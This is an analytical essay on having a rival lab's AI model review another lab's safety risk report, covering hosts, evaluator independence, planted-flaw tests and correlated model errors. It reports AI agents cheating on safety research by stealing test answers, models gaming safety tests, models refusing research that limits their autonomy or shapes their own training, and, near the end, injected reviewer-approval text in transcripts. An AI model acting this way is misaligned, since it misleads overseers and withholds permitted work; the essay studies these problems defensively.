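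**Non-profit evaluators** are the most practical choice for a first review, because METR has already done most of the necessary tasks separately. It has read unredacted risk reports, negotiated redactions and used AI agents to search transcripts. Its main weakness as a host is security, since holding several labs' secrets makes it a target for theft. Since the incidents, METR has hired a head of security and moved its public services onto separate systems.

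**Government institutes** suit the parts of a dossier about weapons, which a non-profit may lack the clearance or expertise to read. Lab A may worry that a government host would pass its findings to regulators, and Lab B may worry about lending its best model to a foreign state. These institutes are also not completely separate from the non-profits. METR lists the UK institute among its funders and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

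The European AI Office has more power than most government bodies, because the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. That power helps with examining Lab A's model, but it would not obviously let the Commission make Lab B lend its own model to examine Lab A's research.

**An industry standards body** could solve the problem of getting Lab B's permission by requiring its members to license their models for reviewing one another's safety research. Lab A then wouldn't have to negotiate with each competitor. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision and can fine or expel them. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced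 models before release, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht cites. But the largest labs would probably write such a body's rules, and might favour themselves.

**Cloud providers** are better at supplying the machines than at judging the research. Google sells access to Claude but also makes Gemini, so it could be a neutral host for some pairs of labs and a competitor to a lab in others. A cloud company also can't give Lab A permission on Lab B's behalf.

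The labs could split the work among several organisations. An evaluator could run the review and publish the findings, using an enclave on a cloud company's machines, while a government institute reviewed the chapters on weapons. More organisations would then have access to part of the dossier, so Lab A should divide the work this way only if the report needs it.

### Access under the Accord and the proposed laws

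Recent pledges and proposals could make it easier for evaluators to examine Lab A's internal work, but they do little about access to Lab B's model. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would make a version of this pledge a legal duty. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for a law on leading AI models, including testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators.

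A law could fill the gap by also requiring any developer that sells access to a model to sell it on the same terms to approved evaluators, for use in reviewing other developers' safety research. Lab B would lose little, because it already sells the model to thousands of customers. It could still refuse access to unreleased models, and a ban on training on the model's output would protect it from distillation.

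Without such a duty, an evaluator embedded at both labs could still be unable to use Lab B's model to critique Lab A's report.

### Evaluators' ties to the labs

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges points out that people would normally think an accountant had a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated someone whose books they were auditing.

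METR has some protection against financial pressure because it is funded by donations and doesn't accept them from employees of leading AI companies. In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million, enough to pay for a critic without relying on free credits. Its staff numbers are harder to increase quickly, because many of the people who can judge a lab's research have worked at one or have friends who do.

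Other hosts could be less independent by Anthropic's own test. An evaluator that also earns fees from helping companies use AI has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the labs. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and Anthropic presents this experience as an advantage. The experience may well help in testing how companies use Claude, but Lab A's competitors might not accept Accenture as a neutral judge of a dispute with Anthropic.

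Using Lab B's model as the critic removes one opportunity for favouritism, since a human reviewer might have friends at Lab A. But the host's staff still decide which findings to confirm, and they could dismiss an awkward one as a false alarm. The host should record a reason for every rejection and let another organisation check a sample. If the critics produced 300 findings and the host rejected 240, a second evaluator could recheck 30 of the rejections in a few days.

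### When outsiders can't use the evidence

Giving evaluators access to a lab doesn't guarantee that the public learns anything useful. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is an example. It was heavily redacted, and much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusions as METR.

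Ajeya Cotra (2026) takes the objection further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, and considers it premature to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" safety. Companies don't make structured claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may also do well on safety tests because its training taught it to game them. Cotra argues that the field can't develop proper standards if evaluators have to rely on private judgement.

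This problem affects cross-lab critique less than general risk assessment, because many research errors are easy to describe without disclosing confidential details. A host could publish that "the script counted 212 crashed tests as safe" without revealing what the tests were or how Lab A trained the model. Another evaluator with access could then rerun the script and get the same number. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

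Other errors will remain hard to publish. If the objection is that a training method made the reasoning traces untrustworthy, the host may be able to say only that it has a serious objection to one claim. Readers would have to trust the host, as they now have to trust METR. The host should therefore publish how many of its serious findings outsiders can check and how many they must take on trust.

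### Whether labs act on outside findings

Even clear findings may not change what a company does. In November 2026 Stephen Casper and three colleagues published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center count of how companies had responded to outside evaluations. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models.

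The researchers classified only 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks. They then looked for company responses to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. They counted a response only if the company publicly documented a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179, or 86%.

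Governments did not make up for this. The researchers found that policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% may overstate the share of findings that companies ignored, because a company that fixed a weakness quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about some repairs, especially to security. METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report shows that private criticism can have an effect, because Anthropic dealt with many of the objections before publication. However, outsiders can't tell a quiet repair from no repair, which is a serious weakness in the present system.

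Lab A also differs from most companies in the count because it asked for the review and can correct a report much more easily than it can retrain a model on sale. It would probably fix a miscalculated average, but it might be less willing to delay a launch if the critic found a central experiment invalid.

Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, based on those used to regulate food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. A broker agreement could include a small version of these procedures. Lab A would publish what it changed in response to each serious finding, and the host would keep its access for another 90 days to check that the changes were made properly. This would at least show outsiders whether the review had any effect.

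### A host that can't stop a release

A host with no legal powers can publish its objections, but it can't make Lab A act on them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen wants measurement standards, ways to tell the right people about failed checks, and a duty to fix faults. The comparison with bank supervisors is weak because, unlike the host, they work for a regulator that can punish the bank.

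METR wrote in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its access at Anthropic has grown a great deal since then but still depends on Anthropic's consent.

Voluntary checks can work when companies have something to gain from them. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* cites Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers participate actively, although they don't have to. Labs might similarly seek reviews if business customers or insurers began asking for them. However, risk reports are much harder to compare than star ratings, and Euro NCAP can test a car without access to the carmaker's trade secrets.

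Lab A wants help finding mistakes, so it doesn't need a host that can stop its launch. A voluntary broker is enough for a lab willing to hear bad news, but a lab that expects an embarrassing result can decline to send its dossier unless a law or a standards body requires the review.

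## Running the review and measuring what the rival's model adds

Once the labs have agreed on the terms and the host, Lab A still has to test whether Lab B's model finds flaws that Lab A's own critic misses. It can plant known flaws in copies of the dossier, run both critics on them, and count the flaws that only Lab B's model finds. It should then compare that count with the number of additional flaws its own critic finds on a second pass, because a second pass may also find new flaws and needs nobody's permission. In published experiments, outside models found additional errors, but fewer than they would have if the errors each model missed were unrelated.

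### Planting the flaws

Someone who did not write the report should plant the flaws and keep the only list of them. Putting a hundred flaws in one 120-page report would mean almost one a page, and a critic might start to treat everything as suspect. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, spread 100 errors over ten psychology papers. Lab A could make ten copies of its report, each with ten of the flaws and a sample of 2,000 transcripts. Having one critic read all ten copies would cost about $800 at the Fable 5.2 price, excluding output.

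Litvak's first batch of errors was too easy for the models. Making harder ones required deleting text as well as altering it, such as removing the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. Seven of the final 100 errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. A risk report can have the same kind of flaw. For example, it can leave out failed runs, and readers don't easily notice the omission. Lab A should therefore plant many of its flaws by deleting text, and put others in the code and transcripts.

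Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, give a method for planting errors in bulk:

1. A program picks out passages that could hold an error, such as equations, claims and descriptions of experiments.
2. A model rewrites some of them and explains why each new version is wrong.
3. A program discards edits that change nothing or overlap.
4. Another model removes edits that look like typos or aren't really errors.
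5. A program inserts the rest.

When the researchers checked 40 of the results by hand, they judged 33 to be real errors, five ambiguous and two not errors. Lab A should check every planted flaw, because a few that aren't clearly errors could hide a small difference between critics. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that errors written by a model may be the kind that models easily notice, so people should write some of the flaws. Lab A can also reuse real mistakes from its earlier reports. *Tampered ML* (2026), which plants flaws in proposals for machine-learning experiments, mentions a benchmark called SPOT that uses real errors from papers with published corrections or retractions.

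The critics must not be able to compare the altered copy with the original. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) notes that a reviewer can't directly look up newly inserted errors online, but this protection weakens once Lab A publishes its report. Lab A should run the test before then or cut off the critics' internet access. It should also label the altered copies clearly and delete them afterwards, so nobody mistakes one for the real report.

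### Giving the critics equal conditions

Lab A should run its own critic twice and Lab B's critic twice, each time in a new session. The second run of Lab B's critic shows whether Lab A needs to use both. If two runs of Lab B's critic find as much as one run of each, Lab A may just need a better critic.

All four runs need the same instructions, files, tools, spending limit and maximum number of objections. Song matched the number of reviews but not the software around the models. Claude ran inside Anthropic's coding tool, GPT-5.4 ran inside OpenAI's, and Gemini ran through an API without extra instructions, so part of the difference between the models' results could come from the software.

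If Lab B's model will receive only a redacted dossier, Lab A should also run its own critic once on the redacted version. Otherwise, if Lab B's model misses a flaw, Lab A can't tell whether the redactions had removed the evidence for it.

Before the critics start, Lab A should remove the names of labs and models from the dossier. When they finish, someone should put all the objections into one format and shuffle them, so that the people judging them don't know which critic wrote which.

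### Judging the objections

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides a good model for the judging. In the study, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they judged whether it mattered, and if it mattered at least a little, whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

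The work took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. If Lab A allowed 20 objections per copy in each run, four runs over ten copies could produce 800. Judging them at that speed would take one person about 127 hours, or just over three weeks, though duplicates would save some time. The judges' time would cost far more than the $3,200 for the critics' reading.

The judges should mark each objection as a planted flaw, a real flaw that nobody planted, or a false alarm. Automatic matching would be faster but less reliable. In Song's experiment, a finding could get credit for pointing to the right line even if it described the wrong problem, and a real flaw that nobody had planted counted as a false alarm. Lab A cares most about the unplanted flaws, because they are mistakes in its actual report.

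### What the outside critic adds

In an illustrative example, Lab A's own critic finds 60 of 100 planted flaws, and a second pass by the same critic finds 4 more.

| Second review | New flaws found | Total found | Gain over a repeat by Lab A's critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's own critic again | 4 | 64 | – |
| Outside critic with unrelated misses | 24 | 84 | 20 |
| Outside critic that finds a quarter of the 40 | 10 | 70 | 6 |
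| The same, with 12 of the 40 in withheld material | 7 | 67 | 3 |

If the outside critic also finds 60% of all flaws and its misses are unrelated to those of Lab A's critic, it should find 60% of the 40 flaws that Lab A's critic missed, or 24. If the same flaws tend to be hard for both, it might find only 10, a quarter of the 40. In the last case, only 28 of the 40 are visible to it, so finding a quarter of those would give 7.

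An outside critic that finds 60 of the 100 flaws might catch 24 that Lab A's own critic missed, or only 10. To judge how useful it is as a second reviewer, Lab A needs to know which flaws each critic found, not just how many.

With only 100 flaws, the difference between 10 and 4 could be luck. Litvak similarly warns about gaps of a few errors. If Lab A planted 300 flaws and got the same proportions, the outside critic would add 30 and the repeat 12, and that difference would be much harder to attribute to chance.

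Lab A should also avoid using the overlap between critics to estimate how many flaws remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. They multiply the sizes of the two catches and divide by the number of marked fish in the second. If two critics each find 60 flaws and 50 are the same, this method gives 60 × 60 ÷ 50, or 72 flaws in all. Lab A would have found 70 and might think it was nearly finished, even if 30 more remained. The method fails here because it assumes that the critics find flaws independently of each other.

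### How much different companies' models err alike

Most research on shared errors uses questions with a fixed set of answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

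Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend after allowing for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. Their measure of similarity is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Researchers scored how similar the mistakes of different AI models are. The score is 0 when two models agree only as much as their accuracy predicts, and rises as they make more of the same mistakes. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups.

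They also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

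Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth, using

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. A φ of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes.

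Pairing judges from different model families helped little. The average correlation was 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them, although the panel had only two pairs from the same family. By the formula, a pair from different families is worth 1.44 votes and a pair from the same family 1.39. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Suppose Lab A's critic and an outside critic each miss 40 of Lab A's 100 flaws. The outside critic will find about 15 of the flaws that Lab A's critic missed if the correlation between their misses is 0.39, and about 10 if it is 0.60. Lab A shouldn't treat these as forecasts, because Kohli measured the correlations on a very different task.

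Models also share errors in other kinds of judgement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

These results are good evidence that models from different companies share errors, but weaker evidence of how much an outside critic would add to a research review. Multiple-choice questions have only a few wrong answers, and an incorrect answer key would make accurate models appear to share a mistake. A research reviewer can miss a flaw for other reasons, such as never opening the file that contains it. Judges on a voting panel can also outvote a model that is right, whereas one correct objection is enough in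 a review because a person can check it.

### Experiments with planted errors

Tests on documents with planted errors are closer to what Lab A would do. Song planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. A new Claude session found 56 of them and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, whereas two Claude sessions together found only 64. GPT-5.4 found 29 of the 94 errors that Claude had missed, but would have found about 40 if the two models' misses had been unrelated.

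That comparison favours the outside critic, but it was one of the better results among the possible pairings of Song's runs. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so luck clearly mattered. Of the 145 errors on which Song could compare them, two GPT reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. The outside models did better than Claude on documents and worse on code, which suggests that Lab A should score the written argument and the experiment code separately.

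Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in research papers from eight fields. With the best review software they tested, GPT-5.5 found 71.6% of the errors in a 24-paper subset. Adding the findings of five models from other companies raised the total to 83.3%, so those models found only about 41% of the errors GPT-5.5 had missed. One of the five, Claude Opus 4.7, found 68.1% of all the errors by itself. If its misses had been unrelated to GPT-5.5's, it alone would have found about 68% of the errors GPT-5.5 missed. Compared with what unrelated misses would predict, the results of both experiments fall between the 24 and the 10 in Lab A's table.

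Litvak got a larger gain from combining models. The best single system found 71 errors, and all the general-purpose models together found 91. But that total came from at least nine sets of reviews, several of them by other GPT models, so it doesn't show what one outside critic would add. Running the same model three times turned up no new errors, so a repeat pass looks even less useful here than in Lab A's table.

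A human reviewer might add more variety than another company's model. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that reviews by different companies' models overlapped by 21%, while reviews by different people overlapped by 3%. The models were still useful alongside people, since about a quarter of their criticisms had no equivalent in the human reviews.

Lab A should repeat its own test whenever either critic changes. In late 2025, the best of the five companies' models in *FLAWS* (2025) found only 39.1% of 713 errors, even with ten attempts to identify each one. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 2026 results because the errors were different. Newer models than any tested in these studies are already on sale.

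### Documented cases of one company's model reviewing another's work

There is no public record of one lab's model criticising another lab's unpublished safety research. Song's experiment used a similar method, with GPT and Gemini reviewing work that Claude had written, but the work was ordinary software and documents, and one researcher outside the labs ran the test. Song also had the models review the study's own analysis code, but had no independent list of the code's errors to score them against.

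*What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026) gives an example of an AI system reviewing a safety paper that tested whether AI agents would carry out harmful tasks. The AI reviewer objected that most of the agents were "Primarily Incapable, Not Safe", because they usually tried to do the harmful task and failed. Llama tried and failed 77.4% of the time. Lab A would want to know if its own report made the same mistake, since a more capable model might succeed. But one good objection doesn't show how often a critic would find such problems, and the paper was not one lab's confidential report on its own model.

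In their 2025 exchange, Anthropic and OpenAI used automated graders on each other's models, but these graded answers and behaviour, not research.

The other cases involve no rival's model, and some involve no model at all. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of Claude agents doing safety research, after discovering that Claude could cheat by stealing test answers or selecting favourable results. Opus 4.8 found cheating attempts in 39 transcripts, or 2.4%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the review caught most attempts, because Claude's attempts to cheat still tend to appear in its reasoning. A GPT or Gemini model could read the same transcripts to test that belief, but Anthropic mentions no such check in its announcement.

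Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's analysis of what happened after training accidentally scored its models' reasoning traces. The reviewer, a Redwood staff member, mostly agreed with OpenAI. This was outside criticism of a lab's safety research, but it came from a person rather than a rival lab's model.

### Favouring its own family

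A critic may be too lenient towards text written by a model from its own family. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that every model ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so Lab A should remove the names but not assume this solves the problem.

The bias also varies between models. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large Gemma and Llama models favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8% and 2.6%, while a large Qwen model was 2.8% harsher on its own family than other judges were. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, but that Llama and Mistral models showed no bias towards their families. Lab A therefore has to test its two planned critics for this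 bias.

A good test has both critics read work from both families, as in *Who Judges Matters* (2026). It also needs an independent measure of quality, because a model might prefer its own family's work because that work is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses trusted reference judgements for this, and Lab A can use the flaws it planted. A model from each lab could write its own version of the test chapters, with equivalent flaws in both versions. If Lab A's critic finds 50% of the flaws in its own family's chapters and 65% in Lab B's, while Lab B's critic finds 60% in both, Lab A's critic is probably too lenient towards its own family.

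An outside critic can make the opposite mistake and treat unfamiliar things as errors. Song attributed 187 of 1,995 false alarms by outside models to the models' own assumptions. Most of these were claims that features or tools specific to the other company's model didn't exist. Lab A can reduce the problem by including a short guide to its internal tools.

### Too many weak objections

A critic can find more planted flaws by objecting to nearly everything. In Litvak's test, the systems that found more errors generally made more comments, and GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning made 704 comments and found 66 errors. Litvak didn't check how many of the other comments were correct.

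Nguyen and colleagues also ran a public review service and used a model to classify the 283 comments that users had voted down. About 39% were false alarms, 17% were trivial, and 15% asked for unreasonable detail. But 22% were correct points that the paper's author had apparently dismissed. So the people who wrote Lab A's report shouldn't decide which objections count.

The clearest warning sign is a rise in the time it takes people to confirm each new flaw. If the outside critic makes 200 objections and finds 10 new planted flaws, checking all the objections takes about 32 hours, or just over three hours per new flaw. If it makes 600 objections and finds the same 10, checking takes more than nine hours per new flaw. The critic's own severity ratings may not help much, because the outside models in Song's experiment gave 55% of their false alarms one of the two highest ratings.

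Lab A can limit the number of objections and require the critic to rank them, but a very low limit could leave out real flaws. Two of the systems that Nguyen and colleagues tested made only five to ten comments per paper and missed most of the planted errors. The limit of 20 objections per copy leaves room for ten planted flaws and ten others.

### Refusals on sensitive topics

The rival's model may refuse to review the parts of a dossier that most need an outside opinion. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested models as research assistants in a simulated AI lab. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.5, and the released version of Sonnet 4.5, often refused to help with research that would make models less autonomous or that contributed directly to their own training or deployment. A model might also refuse to review such research, even though reviewing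 it is different from doing it.

A critic may respond to a chapter on biological weapons with a polite, general paragraph and then move on, which is harder to notice than a complete refusal. To detect this, Lab A should plant flaws in both sensitive and ordinary chapters and compare how many the critic finds in each. It should record refusals and blocked requests separately from reviews that found nothing. If the critic still refuses or misses more flaws in sensitive chapters after Lab B relaxes its filters, Lab A needs a different critic or a human expert for those chapters.

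### Instructions hidden in the dossier

The dossier may contain text that the critic could treat as instructions. Lab A's 40,000 transcripts include the tested model's output and any attempts by testers to manipulate that model. A sentence such as "reviewers have already approved this run" might make the critic skip a transcript, even if nobody intended it to. A model trying to hide its behaviour could also write such a sentence deliberately.

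The critic's instructions should state that everything in the dossier is evidence and that the critic must not follow any instructions it finds there. Lab A can test this by adding a harmless command to one transcript, such as to end the review with the word "heron". Lab A should also put a more realistic sentence beside some of the planted flaws and leave it out beside similar ones. If the critic finds fewer of the flaws that have the sentence beside them, the sentence is influencing the critic.

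Giving each batch of transcripts to a separate session limits the damage that one passage can do. Lab A can also search the dossier for text addressed to reviewers or AI models. If it finds any, it should rerun the batch containing that text with the passage removed and have a person compare the two sets of findings.
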